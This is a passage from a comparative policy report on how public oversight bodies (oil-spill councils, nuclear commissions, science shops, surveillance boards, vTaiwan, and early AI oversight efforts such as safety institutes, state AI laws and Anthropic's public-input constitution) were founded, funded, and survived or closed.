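There is little sign that the oil industry has captured the council by funding it. In 2023, it published a report finding unacceptable safety risks at the terminal. Alaska's senators then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine how well government agencies were overseeing the pipeline.

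Alyeska paid the council about $4.27 million in the 2025 financial year. Much of the increase in its payments since 1990 reflects inflation. The Coast Guard recertified the council in June 2026, after a government shutdown delayed the decision, according to PWSRCAC's *Council recertified by U.S. Coast Guard*.

### France's nuclear commissions

France's local information commissions bring elected officials, campaign groups, trade unions and experts together to discuss a nearby nuclear site. The first began in 1977 at Fessenheim, in Alsace, and another followed near the La Hague reprocessing plant in 1981, according to ANCCLI (2014), the commissions' national federation. On 15 December 1981, Prime Minister Pierre Mauroy issued a circular asking for a commission at every civil nuclear site.

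It is debatable who started the commissions. People had been protesting against the Fessenheim plant since 1971, and Mauroy's government might not have acted without the wider conflict over nuclear power. But the protesters mainly wanted to stop the plants rather than to have a commission discuss them, so under the definition used here, the national system is closer to government-created.

The circular was a weak legal basis because it set out the government's wishes for officials but did not oblige local politicians to follow them. The federation's president later told an inquiry at the Assemblée nationale that few had applied the circular at the time.

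The commissions formed their federation in 2000, and a law of 13 June 2006 gave them legal status. ANCCLI (2017) credits its own 2005 white paper for the law's clear definition of their mission. If that is right, bodies that officials had largely created came to advocate for themselves and helped to win their own statute.

The 2006 law requires plant operators and the nuclear regulator to give the commissions the documents they need, and it allows the commissions to order independent studies, but paying for those studies is harder. The law makes the state and local authorities responsible for funding. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, it also entitles the commissions to a share of the tax on nuclear installations. The member who asked the question calculated that 1% of the tax would bring in €5 million, enough for the commissions to hire staff. Around 2010, another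 member complained to the Assemblée that the government still wasn't paying the commissions from the tax.

That refusal is the clearest example of a decision the commissions failed to change. The decision they claim to have changed is the wording of their mission in the 2006 law. Both decisions were about the commissions themselves, so neither shows whether they have made a nuclear plant safer.

France had 34 commissions in 2020 (ANCCLI, 2020). They still had their legal status in June 2026, when the federation, the nuclear regulator and a national transparency committee issued a joint statement on the law's twentieth anniversary (ANCCLI, 2026).

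### Dutch science shops

Science shops help people question technology without giving them a seat on any official body. For example, a residents' group might ask whether the soil under its houses is polluted, and university students or staff would investigate. This gives the residents evidence to use against a company or council that has its own experts. The shop doesn't oversee anyone itself, so it is only a borderline case of public oversight.

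Science shops grew out of a movement of Dutch students who, in the late 1960s, wanted to make science more democratic and formed small groups to advise citizens' organisations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Holland's unique 'science shops'* reported in 1980 that a group of radical scientists had proposed special institutes for such research in 1976, and that the Labour-led government had backed the idea. The first shops relied on volunteers. Henk Mulder, who coordinated a shop at Groningen, told The Irish Times' *Making the connection* that students and staff in Utrecht and Amsterdam had begun by looking at problems such as soil pollution.

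*Science Shops in Europe* credits a left-wing political programme, rather than volunteers alone, with turning the shops into lasting institutions. The government lost office in 1977, but new shops kept opening, including Groningen's in 1979.

The shops depend on university decisions and money. They have no special right to see a company's records, so their researchers have to use public data or collect their own. The movement most clearly changed the universities themselves, which agreed to pay for research on questions from outside. Its effect on councils and companies is much harder to trace, because the residents' group has to persuade them after the shop hands over its report.

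No law requires universities to run science shops, so each shop depends on its own university. That support could shrink, and the shops later suffered serious cuts, though some adapted. Groningen was still working with other Dutch and Belgian shops in December 2025, according to the University of Groningen's *Science Shops at other universities*, and Living Knowledge's *European Partners* lists shops in Amsterdam, Eindhoven and Leiden.

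### Community boards in AIDS drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States wanted a say in which drugs scientists tested and how they ran the trials. In November 1989, members of the protest group ACT UP turned up uninvited at a meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a government-funded research network. The organisers invited community representatives to the next meeting, in March 1990, and the network formed a 22-member community group that year. This chronology comes from a presentation for IMPAACT, another trials network.

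Treatment Action Group's *HIV Research Advocacy* (2021) instead credits "Storm the NIH", a mass protest at the government's National Institutes of Health on 21 May 1990. But *ACTG Highlights*, a document from the time, dates a patient group in the trials network to January of that year. Activists clearly won the creation of this group, though their best-known protest came after the network had started to make concessions.

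The legal basis for the community boards was a condition of research grants. The federal institute that paid for the trials soon required a board at every HIV trials network and site it funded, according to *Community Engagement in NIAID's HIV/AIDS Clinical Trials Networks*, and there were 138 boards by 2011. A grant condition is easier to change than a statute, but it gives a clinic a strong reason to keep its board. Some boards are older than the network's community group, including Washington University's, which dates to 1988 according to the university's *What is a Community Advisory Board or "CAB"?*

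Board members learn about proposed trials because they help to choose them. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a member with AIDS recalled on the blog of PRIMR, a research ethics organisation, that the board had helped to select the studies its clinic ran and that researchers respected its views. This recollection doesn't establish how often the clinic would have chosen differently without the board. There is clearer evidence that the activists affected the network's meetings, since community members were attending its executive committee's sessions as observers within a year of turning up uninvited.

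In March 2023, all four of the government's HIV trials networks and each of their clinical sites still had community bodies, according to HANC's *DAIDS Community Advisory Boards & Community Working Groups Directory* (2023). Because these boards are a condition of the grants, a cut to HIV research funding could close them even if nobody objected to their advice.

### Two technology offices created by legislatures

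The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces the original idea to worries about environmental damage, but concludes that Congress mainly wanted technical advice from outside the president's administration. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, ran the office (Office of Technology Assessment, *Annual Report to the Congress*, 1996). The public had no formal role in its decisions, so the OTA is useful here mainly as an example of government-created oversight of technology.

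The office had strong rights to information because a majority of its board could vote to subpoena witnesses and documents. Its reports went to the public as well as to the congressional committees that had requested them. In 1983, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. The report was one influence among several, and The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* noted that the office's reports only occasionally had a clear effect on Congress.

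Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, soon after Republicans won control of both chambers and promised to cut spending. Houghton (1995), in *In Memoriam*, gives its closing date as 29 September, while Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, gives 30 September, probably because the first was a Friday and the second was the last day of the financial year. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it remained authorized by law but had no funding.

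Leary described the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as "little known to the public". It had produced nearly 800 reports and had admirers in Congress, but few voters would have noticed its closure. Congress later gave some of its work to the GAO. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year, compared with more than 35 OTA reports a year, though the two totals may not cover the same kinds of document. The GAO's growing role also made it harder to bring back the OTA. A 2019 study for Congress cited that role as the reason for not considering the OTA's revival.

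Denmark's parliament set up its Board of Technology as a temporary body in 1986 and put it on a permanent statutory basis in June 1995. Unlike the OTA, the board made ordinary people central to some of its work. In its consensus conferences, a small panel of residents questioned experts about a technology and wrote recommendations. The board could invite experts and publish what they said, but the panels depended on the experts' cooperation. The board's supporters most often cite a 1987 conference on gene technology, after which parliament left animal research out of a national biotechnology programme. Some politicians may already have wanted to do that.

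In 2011, the government announced its plan to close the board in the 2012 budget. On 18 November 2011, the heads of similar offices elsewhere in Europe sent the Danish parliament an open letter of protest, which their network, EPTA (2011), reproduced. Despite the letter, parliament repealed the board's law in June 2012 (Folketinget, *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*), although the board's end is sometimes dated to the 2011 announcement.

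A private foundation took over the board's name and methods on 20 June 2012. It expected an annual turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) and needed outside clients to pay for projects, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. The foundation planned rules to keep paying clients from influencing the results. It is now called Democracy X. It can still run a citizens' panel, but no law makes it part of the parliament's work.

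### Money, statutes and supporters compared

| Body | Who started it | Legal footing | Who pays | Access to information | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William Sound council | Organised residents | Contract, then statute | Oil industry | Contract gives access to the terminal | Active in 2026 |
| French nuclear commissions | Mostly government, after protests | Circular, then statute | State and local authorities | Statutory right to documents | Legal status intact in 2026 |
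| Dutch science shops | Students and activists | University decisions | Universities | No special right | Some still active in 2025 |
| AIDS trial boards | Activists | Condition of research grants | Research grants | Members see the trials they advise on | Active in 2023 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | Statute | Congress | Subpoena power | Closed in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | Parliament | Statute | State, until abolition | Depended on experts' cooperation | Abolished in 2012, with a private successor |

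As in England, a statute didn't save the two legislative offices, because the legislatures that had created them also decided to end them. The AIDS boards and science shops have lasted without a statute, and France's commissions operated for almost 30 years before they got one. But these cases are weak evidence against the legal-footing hypothesis, because nobody with only executive power seems to have seriously tried to abolish any of the six.

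An oversight body's survival seems to depend less on who funds it than on what the funder loses by stopping. An oil company that stops funding Alaska's council puts its spill plans at risk, and a clinic that closes its AIDS board puts its grant at risk. Congress and the Danish parliament could stop paying and lose only the advice. This explanation was drawn from these cases, so it would need testing on others. It also explains only survival, and a body can last for decades without enough money to use its rights fully, as France's commissions show.

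Information rights were unrelated to survival. The OTA had the strongest power to obtain documents, yet it closed first. That power may have improved its reports, but to survive, a body also needs supporters who will notice if the reports stop.

Supporters are easiest to find in Alaska, where the council's 19 member organisations include towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native organisations harmed by the 1989 spill. Each appoints a representative to the council's board. The Danish board had foreign colleagues who could write letters in its support but couldn't vote in Danish elections. Interest in the Alaskan council still faded, and by 1993 its staff were writing about community apathy and the departure of its first leaders.

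The six cases appear to support the origin hypothesis, but how strongly depends on how France is classified, which is debatable. If France counts as movement-founded, all four movement-founded cases survived in some form and both government-created ones closed. If origin made no difference and the two closures fell at random among the six, the chance that both closed institutions would be government-created is 1 in 15, or about 7%. If France counts as government-created, that chance rises to 3 in 15, or 20%.

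Even the 7% figure is misleading, because these cases are not a random sample. Survivors are over-represented in histories like these, partly because organizations such as PWSRCAC, France's federation and Groningen's science shops can still publish accounts of their own success. Among the legislative offices, closed ones may be over-represented, because the outcry over their closures helped make them famous. The Netherlands' Rathenau Institute, which also assesses technology for a parliament, dates from 1986, like the Danish board, and is still operating. Choosing it instead of the Danish board would have made the government-created group look more durable.

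Failed campaigns are also missing. Cordova's residents asked for a council in 1987 and didn't get one until after a disaster. Congress wrote in the 1990 act that other major oil terminals should eventually have similar programmes, and Steiner proposed a national network of them four years later. The act still provides for only the two in Alaska.

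## Local oversight of surveillance technology and algorithms

Alaska's oil councils have not spread to other American ports, but activists in several cities have successfully campaigned for public bodies to oversee surveillance technology. The best known is the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California. It reviews tools such as drones, licence-plate readers and police software before the city council decides whether to allow them.

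### How a campaign in Oakland became a commission

In 2008, the Port of Oakland received a federal counterterrorism grant that helped pay for a surveillance hub called the Domain Awareness Center. The hub was originally meant for the port and the airport, but by 2013 the city was planning to extend it to the streets. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes plans for facial recognition software and more than 700 cameras, including some at schools and public housing.

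Residents formed the Oakland Privacy Working Group to oppose the plan. The broadcaster KQED reported that the group examined city emails. According to a local newspaper, the emails showed that political protests were a major reason for building the hub. In March 2014, the council restricted the hub to the port and set up a temporary committee to write rules for it. Brian Hofer of the working group co-chaired the committee. In June 2015, the council adopted the committee's rules, which allowed the city to activate the hub only in emergencies such as fires, earthquakes and bomb threats.

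The Oakland DAC Advisory Committee also recommended a permanent body, and the council created the nine-member commission in January 2016. This makes the commission movement-founded, though indirectly. The campaigners first set out to stop a surveillance hub, and an official committee that one of them helped to lead later proposed the permanent commission.

The commission then worked with city staff to draft a surveillance ordinance that would define its own powers. Members began in September 2016, two months after their first meeting, discussed the draft at six monthly meetings and a public hearing, and approved the final version unanimously (City of Oakland, 2017). The council adopted a surveillance ordinance in May 2018.

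### The commission's legal powers

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires a department that wants a new surveillance tool to first give the commission an impact report and a use policy. The report covers the tool's costs, its risks to civil liberties and the alternatives. The policy covers who may see the data, how long the department keeps it and which outside agencies can have it.

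The commission then advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If the commission gives no advice within 90 days, the department can take the policy to the council anyway. The council must consider any advice, but it can still approve the tool if it decides that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties are protected, and that no cheaper or less intrusive option would work as well. The department must then report on the tool every year, and the commission advises whether the city should keep using it.

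The commission therefore has no veto. The ordinance gives residents a stronger way to enforce it, because anyone can sue the city for violating it or a use policy. People whose data the city has misused can recover at least $1,000, and the city pays the legal fees of plaintiffs who win. The council banned facial recognition in 2019. In 2021 it extended the ban to other ways of identifying people from a distance and to predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved.

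All of this rests on a local ordinance, so the state of California could override it, as Tennessee did to Nashville's police oversight board.

### Early successes and missing records

The commission was influential in its first years. At its second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief explained in public for the first time how officers used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to locate phones. The police had used them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy that required warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also looked into how Oakland police had helped with a 2017 raid by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It uncovered a little-known agreement with ICE, which the council later ended.

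Licence-plate readers were much harder to oversee. Hofer, who chaired the commission, asked for records on them in 2019 and still didn't have them all two years later. The records that arrived showed that the FBI had wider access to the scans than police policy allowed. The police also admitted to keeping scans for two years, when their own limit was six months. In February 2021, the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the missing documents. The police then admitted they had never done the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018.

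Hofer sued the city that September as a private individual. The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, told The Oaklandside that misunderstandings were to blame and that nobody was deliberately obstructing the commission. The commission's volunteers couldn't easily check what the police told them. They had no lawyer or investigator, and their only staff support came from DeVries, who also had other duties. Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer concluded that the model couldn't work without an inspector general.

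### The dispute over Flock cameras

Flock Safety installs licence-plate cameras and sells police forces access to the data. Its cameras came to Oakland in 2024 under a contract with the California Highway Patrol. In 2025, the Oakland police asked for their own two-year contract, worth $2.25 million. The contract would have kept about 290 plate readers running, added 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and let the police link private security cameras to the system.

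| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Privacy Advisory Commission | Voted 4–2 against the plan |
| 18 November 2025 | Council's Public Safety Committee | Tied 2–2 |
| 16 December 2025 | Full council | Approved the contract 7–1 |
| 24 August 2026 | City administration | Had still not signed the contract |

Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants, even though Oakland bars its police from helping ICE. Supporters pointed to crime, and the police credited the license plate readers with 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024, according to Piedmont Exedra. These figures don't show how many of the arrests and recoveries would have happened without the readers.

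Soon after the commission's vote, Hofer and another member, Sean Everhart, resigned. Local News Matters reports that they blamed the council's and the commission's growing emphasis on mass surveillance, which is surprising because most of the commission had just opposed the expansion. On 17 November, Hofer, a founder of the commission, went back to pressuring the city from outside by suing it again, alleging that the police had broken their own rules for keeping out-of-state agencies away from Flock data.

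The committee met the next day. More than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them against the contract (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). The vote was tied, and local groups such as the Anti Police-Terror Project, which had urged a no vote, welcomed the result (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*). A tie would normally have sent the police back to the same committee with an amended plan, but the council's rules committee put the contract on the full council's agenda.

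Rowena Brown, one of the two members who had opposed the contract in November, voted for it in December. She and Charlene Wang, who supported the contract, had added tighter limits on data sharing and a requirement for five independent audits over two years. The commission's objections may have helped win these changes, since residents kept citing its vote in their comments to the council on City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*. But the council also faced a lawsuit and a great deal of public anger, and either could have had the same effect.

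Eight months later, the contract was still unsigned. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) interviewed a local reporter who had confirmed this with the police. Without a contract, the police could not add the new cameras or the private feeds. The existing plate readers kept working, probably under the earlier agreement with the highway patrol. The reporter did not know why nobody had signed, but one guess was that the city was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit.

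The commission had advised against expanding the system, and the city had not expanded it, but nothing shows that the advice was the reason. If the city does sign, someone who compared only the advice with the final outcome would count the same vote as a failure.

### The commission's work in 2026

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission kept meeting after the resignations. According to minutes in its June *Meeting Agenda* (2026), it voted in April on four annual reports, including one on Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones, and supported all four. It made one substantive change, refusing to let the police use an annual report to get approval for a new software supplier.

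In June, the commission backed six more reports, including one on the licence-plate readers. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records a 5–0 vote finding that the readers' benefits outweighed their costs and that civil liberties were safe. The members also supported a policy change that would let the police share plate data with two other city departments for illegal dumping investigations.

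Four weeks later, the police told the commission about improper searches of Oakland's Flock data. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information between police agencies, had searched the data 374 times between October 2024 and November 2025. Of those searches, 226 (60%) related to the federal firearms bureau, ATF. The centre had also let another intelligence network run searches on its behalf. The police concluded that some of the searches broke a 2015 state law on sharing plate data, according to minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026). The police had cut off the centre's access in November 2025 and later refused to restore it.

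The police, rather than the commission, found the problem, through an internal audit. The duty to report every year may have encouraged the police to look, though Hofer's lawsuit also came in the month when they cut off access. The commission responded mildly, asking for more information in the next annual report. Its members had also declared civil liberties safe before they heard the detailed account of the searches. Some of them may already have known about the problem in June.

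The commission's membership had also changed since October. Besides Hofer and Everhart, at least two more members had left by June, including Lou Katz, who had served since the beginning. The shift from a 4–2 rejection to a 5–0 endorsement is still weak evidence that the police had captured the commission, because the October vote was about adding cameras and private feeds, while the June vote was mostly about a year's use of plate readers the city already had. Stronger evidence would come from asking former members to judge the June report without knowing how the new members had voted.

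### Survival, activity, powers and influence in Oakland

The commission has survived for more than ten years, and nobody seems to have made a serious attempt to abolish it.

The activity of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission is more fragile. The commission has nine seats and needs five members present to do business. In June 2026, it had only five members, so a single absence would have cancelled the meeting. It apparently didn't meet in May, since it approved April's minutes in June. Katz's *Oakland’s Privacy Advisory Commission (PAC) needs new commissioners*, an undated appeal for applicants, lists four vacancies, including two seats still filled by members whose terms had expired.

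The mayor nominated two people to the commission that summer. A resident objected, in a comment on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission*, that both worked for the same company and that one held a leadership role over the other. Neither was on the list of six members in September. Empty seats could thus weaken the commission without any change to the ordinance.

The commission has kept its powers, and the city broadened its bans on surveillance tools in 2021. The commission has never had the power to block a purchase or the staff to check what departments report.

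The commission's record is most mixed on influence. It clearly affected the rules on cell-site simulators, and its investigation led to the end of the agreement with ICE. It failed to get the plate readers suspended in 2021 and lost the council's vote on Flock in 2025. Its ten favourable recommendations in April and June 2026 provide little evidence of its influence either way, because the departments wanted nearly the same outcome.

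The commission's public support may also depend on what it advises. In December 2025, residents opposing Flock told the council to listen to its privacy experts. Comments on City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* show that by July 2026, when a council committee considered the reports, residents were demanding an end to Flock. The commission had just endorsed continued use of the plate readers. Oakland has an organised constituency for limiting surveillance, but it might not defend a commission that disagrees with it.

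### San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board

San Diego's board also grew out of a dispute over cameras. In 2016, the city approved thousands of "smart" streetlights, which officials presented mainly as a way to save energy and study traffic. The lights contained cameras, and in 2018 the police began using the footage in investigations. Many residents found out only afterwards. Community groups formed the TRUST SD Coalition to demand rules and a public board. The council gave preliminary approval to both in 2020 and completed the legislation in 2022, after long negotiations with city departments and unions.

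The law resembled Oakland's. Departments had to take proposals for surveillance technology to the Privacy Advisory Board and then get the council's approval. The first big test came in 2023, when the police proposed a network of 500 streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers. The council approved it against the board's advice.

The council then changed the law. The original version gave the city a year to review all the surveillance technology it was already using, but the list turned out to be very long, and the council postponed the deadline by three years. In January 2024, it narrowed the range of technology that needed a full review. City departments argued that the law was holding up ordinary tools that posed little risk to privacy. They may have had a point, since a volunteer board that has to review hundreds of items will have little time for the most intrusive ones. But the change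 also reduced the powers the coalition had won less than two years earlier.

The ordinance couldn't protect the board because, as in England, the legislature itself attacked it. The board remained in place and active, but with a smaller remit. In October 2025, five members attended in person, enough to hold a meeting, and a sixth joined by video, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025).

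On 13 October 2026, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn came out against the city's contract with Flock, which supplies the plate readers. This gave the contract's opponents a majority on the council, according to McWhinney (2026), *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*. If the council ends the contract, the city will have moved towards the board's position three years after rejecting its advice.

### New York's task force on automated decisions

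New York City's first attempt to oversee algorithms came from its council. In 2017, Councilman James Vacca proposed that city agencies publish the source code of software they used to make decisions about people, such as how to assign pupils to schools or where to send police. Agencies and technology companies objected that this would create security risks and expose trade secrets. The council instead passed a law creating a task force to study the question. Some advocates had supported Vacca's bill, but there was no organised public demand for a task force, so the task force counts as government-created.

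Under the law, which took effect in January 2018, the task force was to recommend how people could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could tell whether a system treated some groups unfairly, and what should happen if it did. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed officials, academics and representatives of advocacy groups to the task force. Residents could speak at public forums but had no seats of their own.

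The task force had a strong legal basis but poor access to information. The law did not compel agencies to tell it which systems they used, and some members complained publicly that the city never gave them a full list. Members also struggled to agree on a definition of an automated decision system that would cover harmful systems without also covering ordinary spreadsheets. The final report, in November 2019, mostly contained general principles and a call for a central office to coordinate the city's use of such systems.

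The task force then ended, as the law had intended, but it still had some influence. On the day of the report, de Blasio signed an executive order creating an algorithms management and policy officer. The post existed only under that order and lasted a little over two years, until the next mayor, Eric Adams, merged its work into a new Office of Technology and Innovation in January 2022.

New York has also passed several laws on disclosure and testing:

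| Year | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Police must publish policies on how they use surveillance technology |
| 2021 | Employers must get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools |
| 2022 | City agencies must report each year on the algorithmic tools that they use |

The 2022 law created a version of the list the task force had lacked. None of these laws gives residents a standing role like the one in Oakland. A New Yorker can read what the police publish about a new tool, but no public commission has to review the tool before the police buy it. In 2023, the state comptroller found that the city still had no effective system for governing its use of AI.

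### vTaiwan and Join

Taiwan offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between an institution that activists built and one that a government built. In March 2014, students and other protesters occupied parliament for about three weeks over a trade agreement with China. That December, government minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a meeting of g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, and asked for a way to involve the public in writing laws for the digital economy. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combined online discussion with broadcast meetings between officials, companies and citizens. In February 2015, the government's National Development Council opened its own platform, Join.

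vTaiwan counts here as movement-founded because organised citizens built and ran it, although it owed its official role to a minister. Join counts as government-created, but the government might not have created it without the protests.

vTaiwan's best-known case was about Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. In 2015, participants used Polis, a program in which people write short statements and vote on each other's. They can't reply to one another, which makes it harder to pick a fight. The software groups people who vote in similar ways, then looks for statements that several groups support. One of its measures roughly multiplies the share of each group that agrees. Here is an invented example with two groups:

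| | Agree in group of 800 | Agree in group of 200 | Agree overall | Product of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple majority vote would favour statement A, which most of the smaller group dislikes, while the product favours statement B. In the Uber discussion, people who disagreed about the company agreed that its passengers should be insured and its drivers properly licensed. Officials wrote several points like these into new rules in 2016.

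By 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its organisers said that about 80% of them had led to government action. That rate may overstate its influence, because a ministry generally had to agree to take part before a discussion began, so topics on which officials refused to move were less likely to appear. No law required officials to act on the results. Use of vTaiwan then fell sharply, as volunteers tired and ministries brought it fewer issues. It never closed completely, and in 2023 its community took part in a project on public input into AI models.

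Join has a narrower but firmer role. Anyone can start a petition, and if it gets 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the responsible ministry has to reply publicly. An administrative rule, not a statute, imposes this duty, and the ministry can refuse the request. In 2017, the government rejected a petition to move Taiwan into the same time zone as Japan. The same year, a complaint about tax-filing software led officials to invite critics to help redesign it. Join has reached millions of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people, while vTaiwan had reached about 200,000 by 2018. Join also remained in regular use after vTaiwan had faded.

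The comparison isn't exact, because signing a petition takes a minute while a vTaiwan discussion could last for months. vTaiwan may have had more effect on each issue it handled. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who became a minister in 2016, also worked with both platforms, so activists helped shape Join after its launch.

### What the four places can and cannot show

| Body | Who started it | Legal footing | Latest known state | Role in decisions |
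|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's commission | Movement | Ordinance | Active in 2026, with empty seats | Advises before the council votes |
| San Diego's board | Movement | Ordinance | Active in late 2025, with a smaller remit | Advises before the council votes |
| New York's task force | Government | Local law | Ended in 2019, as planned | Made one set of recommendations |
| vTaiwan | Movement, at a minister's request | None | Little used since about 2018 | Officials could use or ignore results |
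| Join | Government | Administrative rule | Outlasted vTaiwan in regular use | Ministries must answer large petitions |

New York's council designed the task force to be temporary, so its end is not evidence of how long government-created bodies last. Join, the only other government-created body in the table, has lasted well.

The two Taiwanese platforms are modest evidence against the origin hypothesis. They share a country, a starting date and a political crisis, yet vTaiwan, which activists built, faded first. Join's rule, paid staff and government budget could explain this. The constituency hypothesis also fits, because vTaiwan lost much of its active constituency as volunteers burned out or moved on.

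The California bodies show that advisory boards backed by a movement can continue after a council overrules them. They don't establish that the movement is the reason, because both boards are also backed by ordinances and no government-created board among the cases here faced a similar dispute. All four places also had active civil society groups and governments that were at least somewhat open to criticism, so these cases provide little evidence about places without either.

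Thousands of American cities use Flock's cameras and many are now reconsidering them, which makes better comparisons possible. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock* (2026) describes cities near Oakland tightening their rules or dropping Flock after criticism from residents, while many of San Francisco's leaders still defend the cameras. If cities without a privacy board are as likely to drop Flock as cities with one, residents' pressure on elected officials probably matters more than a board's advice.

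## Public oversight of AI development so far

Overseeing AI development means watching companies while they train and test new models, often before anyone outside can use them, whereas city privacy boards review existing products. As of December 2026, officials and experts do nearly all of this work. Members of the public have mostly taken part in occasional exercises that the companies ran.

### The British and American institutes

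Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Their staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Both institutes are standing expert bodies that governments created, and neither has seats for the public.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government focused the institute's work on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and dropped bias and freedom of speech. That June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose duties included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

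Ministers could make this change without asking a legislature because neither institute had its own statute. Both institutes survived, so a count of closures would not show the change. But the American institute now had to help the industry whose models it tested, which could make it slower to publish bad news about those models.

The British institute still has the prime minister's attention. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute's leaders wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 to say that nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend. Burnham called for an international agreement on AI the next day. The letter could not have produced the policy in a day, so the two were probably coordinated.

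### State laws and the Manchester Compact

Three American states have passed safety laws for the developers of the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main duties:

| State | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
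| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Get an independent safety audit every year, starting in 2028 |

These duties are recurring and required by statute, but officials and auditors provide the oversight. In California, members of the public can also report incidents, though they have no say in what happens next.

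Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the company helped to pass all three laws. A regulated company's support can mean that a law is sensible, that it is too weak to matter, or that smaller rivals will find it harder to comply. Amodei now wants binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes weakness a less likely explanation for Anthropic's support but doesn't rule out an advantage over smaller rivals.

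Congress could override all of these laws, as Tennessee overrode Nashville's charter. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, so the states had strong support at the time. The states' powers are still limited. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the three laws urged the companies to agree on a shared framework for slowing development, which the lawmakers could not easily order themselves.

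*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's international proposal, whose central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Human oversight" here means people controlling AI systems, which a company's own engineers could do without involving the public.

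The compact is only a proposal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The British government wants international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, Britain could go years without an international agreement or an AI law of its own.

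### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies' public input exercises originate with neither movements nor governments, the two kinds of origin compared so far. They also lack the state approval that Goldfrank and colleagues require of a participatory institution. They are included here because they are the main cases in which ordinary people have had a say in how a developer trains its models.

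Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles against which a model compares possible answers. In 2023, the company and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

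Participants proposed principles and voted on each other's through Polis, the program vTaiwan used for its discussion of Uber. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they thought training couldn't achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

Polis divided the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The researchers ranked the statements by this score and worked down the list until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723, about what a statement gets if 85% of each group agree with it (0.85 × 0.85).

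Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which was written with public input. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about equally well in language and maths. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model obeyed its principles, so the bias scores are the best evidence that public input changed the model's behaviour.

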